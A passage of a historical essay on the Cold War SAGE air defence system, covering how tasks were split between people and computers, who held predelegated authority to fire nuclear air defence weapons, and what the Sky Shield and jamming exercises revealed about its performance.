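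The Air Force chose the MIT design in May 1953. General Earle Partridge, who headed its research and development command, told Chidlaw that it had done so "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) uses as an epigraph Valley's franker remark that anyone who thought SAGE won acceptance "because of its excellence alone" was a potential customer for the Brooklyn Bridge. The decision did not settle why people should work with the machine.

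The two reasons probably applied to different jobs. People painted out clutter, measured heights and rescued failing tracks because the machine could not do these things well enough. The computer could suggest how to commit weapons, and MIT had once planned to let it choose, but the decision was left to an officer. Either the Air Force did not trust the computer's choices or it wanted an officer to answer for them. Both reasons led to the same arrangement in the 1950s, so nobody had to say which applied.

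### The Fitts list

Dividing the work sensibly was difficult because nobody could yet test a system that existed only on paper. In a December 1951 report, the Laboratory for Electronics, a firm working on the Michigan equipment, said that specialists in human engineering could evaluate actual equipment but could not yet analyse a hypothetical system. Forrester agreed completely.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that gave designers a list comparing the abilities of people and machines. People were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, exercising judgement, and reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions. They were also better at remembering large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine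 tasks, calculating, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it completely. A designer could use the list to assign each task in a new system to whichever was better at it.

MIT's 1953 proposal divided air defence in much the same way. The computer would make comparisons and calculate interceptions, while people would recognise complex patterns and draw on experience that nobody could reduce to a procedure. The proposal also gave people the jobs that "do not occur often enough to justify mechanization". People fill a gap in the machine here too, but this gap exists because of cost and closes when automation becomes cheap enough.

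The weakness of Fitts's method is that it compared people with "present-day machines". People's abilities change very little from one decade to the next, so the list goes out of date as machines improve. Detecting faint signals and finding one relevant fact among millions were human strengths in 1951 but no longer are. Licklider saw this problem and wrote that it was hazardous to generalise about computers because their capabilities were "increasing almost daily".

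He generalised anyway. One of his points, better than most on the list, was that people would handle the very improbable cases. A program of the time could deal only with alternatives that its author had foreseen, and it stopped when anything else came up. Each unforeseen event may be very unlikely, but so many are possible that the chance of meeting some of them is often too large to neglect. A faster computer does not solve this problem. However, the argument rests on what programs could not do in 1960, and it would not apply to a machine that coped well with unforeseen cases.

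Including judgement on the list is also a problem. Fitts listed it as an ability, next to hearing faint sounds. If it is only an ability, then whether a person or a machine should decide to shoot down an aircraft depends on which is better at judging, and the answer may change with the next machine. A comparison of abilities leaves out another reason a person should decide, which is that somebody has to be responsible for the decision.

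### When the machine catches up

People who are kept in a system only because the machine can't do their job lose that role once it can. This had already happened to many of the people who copied radar reports onto Plexiglas boards. Cold War Radar's *People under SAGE*, a short web history, describes how the number of fighter control operators fell from the early 1960s and some trades disappeared. Technicians became more important because there was more equipment to maintain. People still made the decisions, based on the computer's assessment.

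Licklider expected machines to take over the decisions eventually too. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and was willing to concede that machines would one day do most of the thinking. A study group looking at the Air Force's future needs had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider thought this left about five years to develop his partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. If SAGE's officers committed weapons only because no program could do it as well, their job was temporary, as the plotters' had been.

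However, people can do more in a job than fill the gap it was created for. Volmar argues that people had given the manual system some slack by filtering information when there was too much to report and putting urgent items first, so that their superiors had less to deal with. Engineers who saw these people as slow and unreliable links tended to underestimate this contribution, and a designer who replaced them one task at a time could remove a useful safeguard without noticing.

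A human role that begins as a stopgap can also be kept later for a better reason. In October 1960 General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's second most senior officer, told its Scientific Advisory Board that command systems must enable a human to command the forces. He warned that too much sophistication could lead to "the system commanding and controlling the forces". Because he objected to the system being in command, a more capable computer would not have answered his objection. According to Volmar, everyone represented at the meeting shared LeMay's premise that computers should strengthen human decision-makers and not replace them. Present-day arguments that the law requires human judgement in an attack are also meant to hold however good the machine becomes.

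LeMay was speaking two years after the first direction center opened, and about the many command systems that followed SAGE, so his speech does not establish why Forrester and Valley kept people in theirs. But if there is now a good reason for a person to decide, it holds even though people were first put at the consoles because computers could not recognise patterns.

The reason for keeping a person in the system affects what that person needs. An operator kept to recognise patterns needs a clear picture and can leave once the computer recognises them better, but an officer kept to take responsibility for an attack needs the authority to refuse it, time to think and a way to find out that the computer is wrong. Changing the stated reason for the job provides none of these. LeMay worried that a commander pounded with "facts, facts, and more facts" could become confused, and a confused commander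 would be making the decision in name only.

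## Who had the authority to fire

Taking part in an attack is different from having the authority to order it. The technician who pressed the buttons for Odle at Duluth took part in every interception but made none of the decisions. President Eisenhower authorised air defence commanders in 1956 to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, so in a real attack he might have learned of the first explosion after it happened.

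### What made an aircraft hostile

The American government adopted its basic rules on 24 September 1952, in a "Policy Statement on Interception and Engagement of Hostile Aircraft". No fighter carried a nuclear weapon at the time, so the policy presumably dealt with which aircraft commanders could attack. In April 1956 Eisenhower also allowed them to use nuclear weapons, in an "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* cites both documents as the basis of commanders' authority, which they exercised under procedures revised in December 1956.

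*The Heyday of Nuclear Air Defense* (Bright, 2012) quotes two of the conditions in the 1956 authorization. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against an aircraft that "commits a hostile act" or one "manifestly hostile in intent". Dropping a bomb is plainly a hostile act, but by then it is too late to prevent the attack. The condition about intent allowed commanders to attack earlier, but it required someone to infer a crew's purpose from what their aircraft was doing. The word "manifestly" suggests that a missing flight plan would not be enough.

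It is harder to establish who could make that judgement. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command formed in 1957, described the engagement rules in its historical summary for the end of that year. When the US military released those pages in 2016, it withheld most of the account of the American regulation because it was still classified. The rest shows that the division commander was the key figure. He controlled all the weapons in his sector, set the firing status of the Army's anti-aircraft units, and could order them to "Hold Fire" while friendly aircraft passed through.

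He could also let a senior director at a direction center order Hold Fire. The director had to report the order at once, and it lapsed automatically unless the commander confirmed it immediately. A broken telephone line that prevented confirmation would therefore have released the missile units from the order to stop firing.

American missile units near the border could fire at an aircraft over Canada only after their division commander got permission from the Canadian sector commander, who would normally clear specific targets. At Thule, the American base in Greenland, a local deputy could order an engagement because communications were so unreliable, but only after making every effort, within a reasonable time, to reach the division commander. Neither the State Department nor Denmark, which governed Greenland, had approved the Thule rules.

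### The case for deciding in advance

Before the military had nuclear anti-aircraft weapons, only the President could permit the use of an atomic weapon, and he had to do so explicitly each time. Eisenhower asked a panel of 42 outside experts under James Killian, the president of MIT, to study the danger of surprise attack, and the panel challenged this rule. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, sets out the panel's argument of February 1955.

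Killian's panel wanted nuclear warheads to become "the major armament" of air defence. Supporters of such warheads argued that a large blast would make up for poor aim and destroy the bombs along with the bomber. The panel also wanted defenders to attack as soon as they had identified the bombers, while they were still far from their targets. But the time after detection would be short and hectic, perhaps too short to get the President's permission and still act on it. The panel therefore recommended giving the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

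The case for letting a general explode nuclear weapons over his own country depended partly on the assumption that their effects would be small. The panel said that firing every air defence warhead would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb, and that the added radioactivity would be "of no consequence at all".

There was some evidence that getting permission could be slow. In March 1956 the Department of Defense (1956) told Eisenhower that a practice alert the previous June had shown that there could be serious delays in authorizing the transfer of atomic weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military. This was a test of obtaining the weapons, and the department added that having them did not imply authority to use them. But if officials were slow to authorize a transfer during a practice alert, they were unlikely to be faster during a raid.

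The national security policy of March 1956 allowed for authorization "given in advance". *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, part of President and the Bomb, an online archive of nuclear documents, describes that phrase as a hint of what was coming. Eisenhower approved the air defence authorization in April. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, which Lay wrote as executive secretary of the National Security Council, gives the date as the 18th, while the Joint Chiefs give the 19th. The authorization applied in the United States, its territories and the coastal identification zones, the belts of offshore airspace where crews had to identify themselves.

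Eisenhower decided how commanders could use nuclear air defence weapons before they had any. The first nuclear-armed fighters stood alert on 1 January 1957, more than eight months after his decision.

### "Without reference to anybody"

The authorization did not stay secret for long. In September 1957 *U.S. News and World Report* asked General Earle Partridge, who now headed Continental Air Defense Command, whether he needed the President's permission to use an atomic rocket. He said he did, but Eisenhower had already given it. If a hostile aircraft was in the system, Partridge could use, "without reference to anybody, any weapon at our disposal". He did not have to contact Washington, though he expected to be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

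In Partridge's account, the only thing left to establish was that the aircraft was hostile. Eisenhower had already approved the use of nuclear weapons against any aircraft that somebody might later identify as hostile, so a decision that had belonged to the President now depended on how the aircraft was identified.

Bright calls the disclosure accidental, although the Pentagon had approved the article before it appeared. The article drew little attention until October 1958, when the *New York Times* cited it. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, then discovered that Partridge's command had received an order a month earlier to stop discussing the subject. Partridge had disregarded the order because its wording left him unsure whether it applied to him. The order concerned only publicity, but a general with advance permission to use nuclear weapons had interpreted it in the way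 that let him carry on. Quarles sympathised with his confusion and told Eisenhower that clearer regulations were on the way.

Eisenhower worried about this kind of looseness in a much broader set of instructions. On 22 May 1957 he had approved in principle the use of nuclear weapons without a new order against attacks from the sea and attacks on American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Commanders could not act on this until the Defense and State Departments had agreed on detailed instructions, which took more than two years. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes an early draft that ruled out a nuclear response to minor attacks and required commanders to report any use to the President immediately.

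At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower objected that delegating authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that a rapid response might need "greater delegation", according to the record published by the National Security Archive (2001). He wanted only six or seven top commanders to see the instructions for delegation, and he was still tightening their language in November 1959. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which passed the instructions to the head of the strategic bomber force, required each commander to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". A commander held the authority only until he could reach the President or someone empowered to act for the President.

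The instructions left the air defence authorization unchanged. The broader instructions defined an attack as a major assault that posed a vital threat to the country or its main forces, while a single aircraft could meet the conditions Bright quotes for air defence. The difference makes some sense, because a small warhead exploding high over Maine was less likely to start a war than one fired at Soviet territory, and a single bomber could destroy a city.

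### Nuclear weapons on fighters

The main nuclear weapon for fighters was the Genie, an unguided rocket with a warhead of about 1.5 kilotons. According to Ray's *Nuclear Armament*, an official history for Air Defense Command, the rocket could fly about six miles and destroy anything within a mile of the explosion.

The Joint Chiefs let fighters fly with live Genies only when NORAD was at Air Defense Readiness or a higher state of alert. According to NORAD's historical summary for late 1958, only NORAD's commander, his deputy or a designated representative could declare a form of Air Defense Readiness in which all air defence weapons were ready for combat. In 1960 NORAD replaced these conditions with a numbered scale of five levels. Fighters could then take off with nuclear weapons only at DEFCON 1, the highest level, or in an Air Defense Emergency.

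This rule divided the fighters at each base. Two stood ready to take off within five minutes, carrying only conventional missiles, because their pilots might have to inspect unidentified aircraft. In the late 1950s, two more waited on thirty-minute alert with Genies. Air Defense Command wanted pilots to carry Genies on identification flights in case the unknown aircraft turned out to be hostile. It argued that the authorities could control the contamination if a fighter crashed, but the Joint Chiefs refused.

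The ban was meant to prevent an accident in peacetime, but it also gave people more time to identify an unknown aircraft. The first pilot to approach one could not use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if he misidentified the aircraft.

Once NORAD had declared the necessary alert, the choice of fighter seems to have remained with the weapons directors, who also committed conventionally armed fighters. To fire a Genie, the pilot had to use two cockpit switches, one that selected the weapon and one that armed it, both held by safety wire and seals. The pilot was to break the seal on the selector only after receiving confirmation that hostile aircraft were present, and to secure the switch again before landing with an unused rocket. Eisenhower signed these safety rules in late 1959. They made an accidental firing unlikely, but a pilot could have followed them and still fired because of a mistaken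 confirmation.

Allied governments had to agree to parts of the arrangement. According to NORAD's summary for the second half of 1959, American fighters could carry nuclear weapons over Canada from June 1959, once NORAD's commander had declared Air Defense Readiness. In the *Request for Authority to Provide Atomic Weapons for U.K. Air Defense Forces* (October 1959), the Secretaries of Defense and State proposed arming British fighters with Genies. The Royal Air Force would declare the alert and identify the target as hostile. The American commander in Europe or a higher authority would have to confirm the alert, and the commander or his representative would have to confirm the identification. An American officer would therefore be able to reject any target, if he could be reached in time.

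### The switches for BOMARC

The Air Force considered a conventional warhead for BOMARC but dropped the idea before the missiles entered service in 1959, so anyone who launched one in combat would have been using a nuclear weapon.

Fewer people could fire a BOMARC missile than could send a fighter. According to Ray's *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament*, a companion history, only the senior director and the senior weapons director had access to the special launch switches in the direction center. A sealed mechanical guard covered each switch, and at first nobody could break the seal except at maximum readiness. This was a problem for sector commanders, who wanted proof that the missiles would respond to the computer's signals. In 1961 the Department of Defense let crews use the switches for tests if they first made the missile inert.

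The safety rules were supposed to require deliberate action at both the direction center and the missile site, so that an operator at either end could not launch a missile alone. The first model of BOMARC needed up to two minutes to launch, while the second, the B model, needed thirty seconds.

In January 1962 an Air Force safety team at Langley, Virginia, found that the rule had failed for the B model. One person who knew the equipment could launch a missile without authorization from either the missile site or the direction center. One method was to insert a false track, already labelled hostile, into certain computer tapes. A saboteur who did this would not need access to the guarded switches.

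The Air Force responded by requiring two qualified people to be present whenever anyone worked on the vulnerable equipment, and by controlling the storage and inspection of the tapes. These measures made a lone launch harder but did not restore the separate action at each end. By the end of 1962 the Air Force's nuclear safety group had concluded that the launch circuit itself had to change. The solution, adopted in July 1963, was to break the connection by pushing a blank telephone plug into a socket at the missile site. A red streamer at least ten inches long hung from the plug so that people could see it. The duty officer was to pull the plug out when the direction center told him to.

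Canada divided authority further by separating control of the warheads, control of the missiles and authority to fire. *Secrets of the BOMARC* (Maloney, 2014) reports that American custodians held the keys to the missile shelters at Canada's two BOMARC sites. Canadians ran the sites and helped to load the warheads but could not enter the building where Americans maintained them.

### One aircraft, several chances to stop

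Suppose the unidentified jet from the earlier example approaches New England late in 1963, after the Air Force has fitted the BOMARC plugs. NORAD is at normal readiness. A weapons director sends one of the two conventionally armed fighters to identify the jet. If the pilot finds an airliner with a broken radio, he reports it and the interception ends.

Now suppose the jet opens fire on him. It has committed a hostile act, so under Eisenhower's authorization commanders may use nuclear weapons against it. The pilot has none. Other fighters have them but cannot take off with them until NORAD's commander, his deputy or his representative raises the alert. Whoever decides knows only what the direction center has reported and what is happening in other sectors. He can prevent the use of nuclear weapons by not raising the alert. If this is the only suspicious aircraft over North America, he might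 well do that and leave it to conventional missiles.

If tracks of other apparent bombers persuade him to raise the alert, the decision to fire passes to officers below him. The weapons director can send a fighter armed with a Genie, or one of the two senior officers can order a BOMARC launch. The division commander can overrule any of them. These officers have the computer's tracks, the identification section's labels and the first pilot's report, which helps them judge this jet but contains no information about the other aircraft on the screen.

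The pilot of the second fighter can still refuse to break the seal, or break it and not fire. He has the fighter's own radar and, on a clear day, his eyes. But he may release the rocket miles from the target, and at night or in cloud he is probably firing at a radar echo that someone else has told him is hostile.

The duty officer at the BOMARC site has far less information. He can prevent the launch by leaving the plug in its socket, but his job is to remove it on a proper order. He has no reason to doubt that order unless something about the order itself looks wrong. The missile has no pilot who could refuse to continue after launch.

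Eisenhower's successor could also stop the attack if somebody reached him before the weapon exploded. Commanders could still call him under the authorization, and Partridge had expected to be on the telephone. But if the call failed, the attack could go ahead because an earlier president had already authorized it.

### What the Cuban crisis added

Advance authorization let President Eisenhower make a grave decision without haste. He could hear from scientists, diplomats and generals, and the Joint Chiefs could work out when fighters should carry the weapons. Nobody could have done this properly with bombers approaching. The authorization would also have remained in force if Washington had been lost. Some people now argue, on similar grounds, that setting limits beforehand can amount to control of an autonomous weapon.

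The drawback was that Eisenhower had to decide about aircraft he would never see. Lay noticed how difficult this could be when he reviewed the broader instructions in 1958. The draft defined an attack as a major assault, yet gave as an example one submarine trying to enter an American port submerged. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified aircraft or submarine taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether, during fighting in the Middle East, it might belong to a country there instead. An officer who met such an aircraft would have to answer that question within minutes.

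Eisenhower's planners had not expected bombers from the south, and Florida had no anti-aircraft missiles when the Cuban crisis began in October 1962. General John Gerhart, NORAD's commander, sent a battalion of the Army's Nike-Hercules missiles there by train. The plan for the area allowed only conventional weapons. Gerhart protested to the Joint Chiefs that if Soviet bombers came from Cuba it would be "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability", and asked whether the plan had changed his standing authority to use nuclear weapons.

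The Joint Chiefs repeated that the defence of Florida was to be "nonnuclear". Gerhart's forces could use nuclear weapons only if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" pointed to a wider attack. They could no longer use them against a few bombers from Cuba just because the bombers were hostile. The chiefs had time to think about this case, and they overrode a general permission that did not fit it.

The chiefs were less well informed about the weapons. Gerhart had warned them that most Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads. An Army general in their war room asked whether this was true, and the answer logged on 31 October was that it mostly was. Thirty-four sites had two conventional warheads each, for a total of 68, while the single battalion sent to Florida had taken 72. If the chiefs had wanted the same restriction across the country, most Nike-Hercules units would have had almost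 nothing to fire because of decisions about warheads made years earlier.

The crisis also showed that the people who made the safety rules could relax them. NORAD's alert never went above DEFCON 3, well short of the level at which fighters could fly with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless authorized 169 nuclear-armed fighters to fly to 16 other bases, so that a missile attack would not catch them on the ground. Air Defense Command's pilots had never flown with live nuclear weapons before. They made 517 such flights during the crisis, without a serious accident.

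Air Defense Command took this as a reason to ask for more freedom, including permission to send Genies on identification flights at DEFCON 3. It was still waiting for an answer in mid-1963. The advance authorization remained in force for years. Bright writes that the government is believed to have withdrawn it in about 1976, when few nuclear anti-aircraft weapons were left.

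## How well the crews and computers performed

Between 1960 and 1962, NORAD held three exercises, called Sky Shield, to test whether the crews could find enemy bombers and get a weapon to them in time. American bombers played the Soviet force, and the authorities grounded civilian aircraft across the United States and Canada for up to twelve hours. Nobody carried nuclear weapons or fired live ammunition.

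### Sky Shield

General Partridge conceived the first live test of the whole continental defence and planned it for September 1959. NORAD, under its new commander, General Laurence Kuter, called it off a few days beforehand. Roger Mola reconstructed what followed in *This Is Only a Test* (Smithsonian magazine, 2002).

The first Sky Shield ran for six hours in the early morning of 10 September 1960. Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, sent 310 B-47s and B-52s, some at high altitude and some low. About 360 interceptors made 1,129 flights. Pilots tried to engage a bomber on 730 of those flights and patrolled on the rest. Missile crews simulated another 402 engagements, 52 of them with BOMARC. Together, the pilots and missile crews made more than three attempts for every bomber, so a shortage of weapons was probably not the main difficulty.

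The second exercise, on 14 October 1961, lasted twelve hours and involved 50 percent more fighter flights than the first. B-47s came in low and dropped chaff, clouds of metal-coated filaments that return a radar echo. B-52s crossed central Canada at around 40,000 feet, and eight British Vulcan bombers flew above them at 56,000 feet. Reporters at the McGuire direction center watched operators aim light guns at new blips and mark them "P" for pending, then change the letter to "F" for friendly or "K" for "faker", an exercise target. The sector's commander told the reporters the attack had been "pretty near continuous". A fighter crew claimed the first kill of the day, a Vulcan near Goose Bay in Labrador. The crew had not detected the other Vulcans in its group, which flew on and landed in Newfoundland.

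The third exercise, on 2 September 1962, largely tested how quickly air traffic controllers could clear civilian aircraft from the sky, rather than the air defence crews and computers. The Air Force launched 319 small jets from unannounced places to imitate civilian traffic, and controllers directed them to land at airports away from the likely targets. The last landed after 49 minutes in Canada and 72 in the United States.

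### One bomber in four

NORAD gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff an exhaustive report on the results and then locked it away. The Department of Defense would not acknowledge that it had measured the system's performance in detail. Most of the results became public in 1997, and Mola's article, which draws on them, appears to be the source of the best-known figure. He wrote that if the bombers had been Soviet, "no more than one-fourth would have been intercepted".

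Mola does not say which exercise the figure comes from or how NORAD counted an interception. *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, a web page by the Air National Guard's 142nd Wing, assigns it to the second exercise and says the defenders defeated "about 25%" of the attackers, whereas Mola gives the figure as an upper limit. It is safer to treat the figure as a rough summary of the exercises together.

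Other results in Mola's article suggest how the bombers got through. Nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection. Of the aircraft that radar detected, 40 per cent evaded tracking by changing height or the size or shape of their formation. If both figures describe the same low-flying bombers, radar detected about fifty of every hundred and kept tracking about thirty. Most failures to stop a bomber would therefore have happened before an officer could assign it as a target or a pilot could try to intercept it.

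The figure also describes the whole defence, including the Arctic warning line, the fighters and the Army's missiles. SAGE tracked less than a third of the total mileage the aircraft flew within radar coverage, which is a more direct measure of its own performance. But the network was still under construction. The first exercise took place only two years after the first direction center opened, when manual centers must still have directed part of the defence. Nearly all the SAGE centers were working by 1962.

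Kuter refused to give a score at the time, insisting that the exercise was "by no means, a contest between offensive and defensive forces" and that safety restrictions had distorted many of the results. The point was fair, although he had an obvious interest in playing down a poor result. Some of the distortions helped the defenders, who knew the date of the exercise. NORAD also counted anything below 5,000 feet as low, although it admitted that a real enemy would fly lower still, where its radar was weakest. Some bomber crews caused other difficulties by straying from their assigned routes and heights, which forced NORAD to send up reserve fighters to identify them.

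Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, argues that the exercises exposed the weakness of flying in formation at high altitude, a tactic Strategic Air Command had kept since the Second World War. The command switched to single aircraft at low altitude and cancelled planned high-altitude bombers. The defenders had evidently done well enough against the old tactics to make the bomber force abandon them.

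### Jamming

Chaff is the simplest way to confuse a radar. The other main way is to broadcast noise on the radar's frequency to hide the aircraft's echo. A spot jammer covers a single frequency, a sweep jammer moves back and forth across a range of frequencies, and a barrage jammer covers a wide band at once.

In a history of radar jamming up to the end of 1962, NORAD describes how the defenders lost an early lead. Around 1955, a radar operator could change frequency by flicking a switch, while the jammer in the aircraft had to be retuned mechanically and always lagged. The carcinotron, an electronically tuned tube that came later, could sweep a band so quickly that it had much the same effect as jamming all of it. In October 1956 and January 1957, Strategic Air Command's bombers tried chaff and new jammers against the manual system. The bombers blotted out radars completely, and controllers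 could hardly direct any interceptions.

In the Deep River tests of SAGE in 1961 and 1962, thirty to forty bombers at a time flew twelve missions against one region, with varying amounts of jamming. Without jamming, SAGE's surveillance of a moderate-sized force at high altitude was "practically 100 percent effective". Chaff and moderate jamming impaired surveillance slightly, but barrage jamming with carcinotrons impaired it seriously, especially when the bombers also manoeuvred.

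Deep River and Sky Shield gave very different results, but they are compatible, because the computer tracked well when the radars supplied clean data and the attackers strongly influenced whether they did. The results for chaff are harder to reconcile. It was a minor nuisance in Deep River, but in Sky Shield it disrupted SAGE more than the advanced jamming NORAD had prepared for. Sky Shield involved more bombers, many of them flying low, and they may have dropped much more chaff.

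When noise hid the echoes, the AN/FST-2 at the radar station could process the noise as radar returns and send it to the direction center. Engineers added circuits to reduce these false returns, each suited to a different kind of interference. At stations with an anti-jamming console, an officer could see the interference directly in the unprocessed radar picture and control the circuits from one place. People further along the line mostly saw the AN/FST-2's processed output.

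If the tracking program still could not follow the aircraft, operators had to start and correct the tracks by hand. Smithsonian magazine reports that chaff made this necessary during Sky Shield, and that the bombers stayed obscured until they were well past the line where they could release their weapons.

Tracking by hand was a poor substitute for tracking by computer. The McGuire computer could follow 400 aircraft at once, while one operator using the British naval system that Michigan wanted to adapt could probably manage about ten. At that rate, replacing the computer would take roughly forty people who did nothing else. The 1957 tracking program provided for five track initiators. Even with help from track monitors, the crew was too small to take over the computer's job in a large raid, when jamming was likely to be heaviest.

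Tests in 1958 showed that modified radars could resist jamming, but delays and budget cuts held up the modifications. By the end of 1962, the Air Force had fitted the new equipment to 25 of the 135 height-finding radars due to receive it and to none of the 124 gap-fillers. The data link to the fighters and missiles was also vulnerable to jamming. Air Defense Command wanted to protect it with directional antennas, at a cost of about $23 million, and argued that it made little sense to protect the radars but not the link. The Department of Defense, however, had decided not to upgrade SAGE any further. In March 1962, NORAD warned that it could not be sure of controlling its weapons under heavy jamming.

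The crews were also short of practice. They depended on Strategic Air Command for most of their training against jamming, and it had other priorities. After one of its bombers collided with a fighter in February 1958, live jamming exercises stopped until October. When they resumed, the bombers carried equipment designed to jam Soviet radars, much of which did not match NORAD's frequencies. Partridge told the Air Force's chief of staff in March 1959 that, with the training crews were getting, air defence could achieve at most half its effectiveness in an emergency. This was a commander's estimate in a letter asking for more aircraft, so it may be too pessimistic.

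### What crews learned under load

The Air Force already had evidence that practice could greatly change a crew's performance. It came from RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica that worked for the Air Force. In August 1950 the psychologist John Kennedy, a RAND consultant, urged RAND to study how people behave as part of a system of people and machines. RAND set up the Systems Research Laboratory the following May, according to a history by the System Development Corporation (SDC), the company that later ran the training. The laboratory's early research staff were three psychologists and a mathematician, Allen Newell.

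Analysts predicting how well a military system would work usually lowered their estimates to allow for the people in it. *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) calls this a "degradation factor". Chapman and his colleagues suspected that people could also make a system work better than its designers had planned. A crew that wanted to reach a goal and could see how far short it had fallen might change how it worked.

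The researchers built a replica of an air defence station and ran four experiments in it, each with about forty men over six weeks. The men filled every job found in a real station, and events unfolded at real speed. A computer prepared the radar information in advance, and the researchers worked out by hand what happened once a fighter met a bomber. They told the crew the results, then set harder and harder problems.

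The crews worked in a manual center. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* dates the work to between 1952 and 1954, at least four years before the first SAGE center opened, so no computer did the tracking for them. The experiments show how people cope with a heavy load of information when they process it themselves, but they don't directly measure how well people supervise a machine that processes it.

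By the end, the crews could handle several times as much traffic as at the start. Chapman writes that they had learned to tell important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it. In an air defence station, that could mean spending less effort on an aircraft heading safely out to sea and more on an unidentified one. Chapman attributed the improvement to practice, realistic conditions and being told how they had done.

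The crews learned by trial and error what they could safely ignore, whereas SAGE's 1957 tracking program followed prewritten rules to make room when its channels were full. Ignoring information is a risky way to gain capacity, and Chapman does not report how often a crew ignored something that turned out to matter.

The crews may not have improved entirely by themselves. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical paper on the experiments, describes psychologists struggling to keep their distance from the people they were studying, because the simulation needed them to intervene constantly. That does not make the improvement unreal, but a crew at an ordinary radar station would not have had a team of researchers running its exercises and giving it feedback.

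The results impressed the Air Force enough for it to ask RAND for a System Training Program for Air Defense Command. The programme ran simulated raids at working stations, where crews practised together and learned how they had done. SDC took it over and continued it into the SAGE years. The programme outlasted much of the network. Volmar reports that SDC's air defence work, once worth $40 million a year, had fallen to $5 million by 1971, and that this remaining money paid for what was left of the training.

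Chapman explains that the laboratory's researchers could compute the raids in advance because the crew's actions had little effect on what the bombers did next. A real attacker could change course or switch on a jammer when fighters appeared, so crews trained on these problems would get plenty of practice at handling heavy workloads but less at handling an opponent who responded to them.

### What only a war could have tested

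Exercises could measure how many aircraft the radars detected, how long the computer tracked them and whether fighters reached them, but every kill was an assumption because nobody fired a Genie into a formation of bombers. Kuter acknowledged that the exercise also left out nuclear explosions and other battle damage. A war would have begun with some radars and telephone lines out of action, possibly after missiles had struck the direction centers. The radars would also have faced Soviet jammers, whose performance NORAD could only estimate.

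Sky Shield also made identification easier. The authorities cleared away civilian traffic, partly so that the bombers could jam freely, and this spared the crews from having to tell an attacker from an airliner with a missing flight plan. In a surprise attack, the airliners would still have been in the air. The third exercise suggests that clearing American airspace would have taken over an hour, even with controllers who were expecting the order, and a bomber at 600 miles an hour would have flown more than 600 miles in that time. The two mock attacks therefore didn't test the identification staff in the conditions of that first hour, when their decisions would have been hardest.

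An operator who wrongly marked an aircraft "K" in Sky Shield spoiled an exercise result, but the same mistake in wartime could have led to a nuclear explosion beside an airliner. No exercise with unarmed fighters could establish whether officers in wartime would have become more careful, hesitated too long, or trusted the label because they had no time to do anything else. The published results give the numbers of detections, tracks and interceptions, but contain almost nothing about whether the people in charge made good decisions.

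### The historians' verdicts

The historian Paul Edwards gives the harshest well-known judgement in his book *The Closed World*, where he writes, in a passage that Volmar quotes, that SAGE "would not have worked". He argues that it was easy to jam, that its control centers would have been among the first targets in a nuclear war, and that the military had "fudged" tests to hide its flaws. He adds that many of the people who worked on it knew how little it could do.

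NORAD's own records support him on jamming, but they also show that the system tracked high-flying bombers very well when nobody jammed its radars. The evidence for the charge of fudging is mixed. Sky Shield was certainly artificial, and the government hid the results from the public for decades. But the secret report was damning, so NORAD does not seem to have deceived itself in this case.

Edwards thinks SAGE did work in other ways that did not depend on shooting down bombers. It served as industrial policy by putting government money into the new computer industry, and as ideology by giving people an impression of active defence that relieved some of their helplessness about nuclear war.

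Engineers who had built SAGE wrote a good deal of its history. Jacobs's *The SAGE Air Defense System* (1986), for example, is a personal account that begins with his arrival at MIT's Digital Computer Laboratory. Volmar finds that later judgements of SAGE have mostly been favourable and tend to rest on technologies that came afterwards, from automated machine tools to the internet. He points out that nobody could have promised these benefits when the Air Force was deciding whether to pay for SAGE, and that the people who told the story had staked their careers on the project. The engineers' technical achievement was real, but it does not show that the crews could have stopped a raid.

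Volmar offers an organisational explanation, arguing that the Air Force built separate command systems that each looked reasonable to their users but together did not provide a defence against nuclear war. The systems did satisfy the government's need to act, because officials could turn awkward questions about political organisation into popular technology programmes.

The record on jamming fits this account rather well. Air Defense Command had the computers, but Strategic Air Command had most of the aircraft that could give air defence crews realistic practice, and the Department of Defense controlled the money for protecting the data link. Crews went without proper training for months at a time because the two Air Force commands had different priorities, and a better tracking program would not have fixed that problem.

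## How much time people have to review a decision

A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour would reach a city twenty minutes after radar first detected it 200 miles away. A SAGE crew would have had much less than twenty minutes to decide whether to attack it, because a fighter still had to take off and reach the bomber while it was a safe distance from the city. Whether a machine is "faster than human review" depends on how much time people have left to decide and how many other decisions they have to make in that time.

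### Two formulas

The first formula gives the window, the time in which somebody can decide and still affect the outcome:

*window = (detection distance − last useful engagement distance) ÷ closing speed − system delay*

The detection distance is how far away the attacker is when a sensor first picks it up. The last useful engagement distance is the closest the attacker can come before shooting it down no longer helps. The system delay is the time needed for everything except deciding, such as establishing a track, launching a weapon and flying it to the target.

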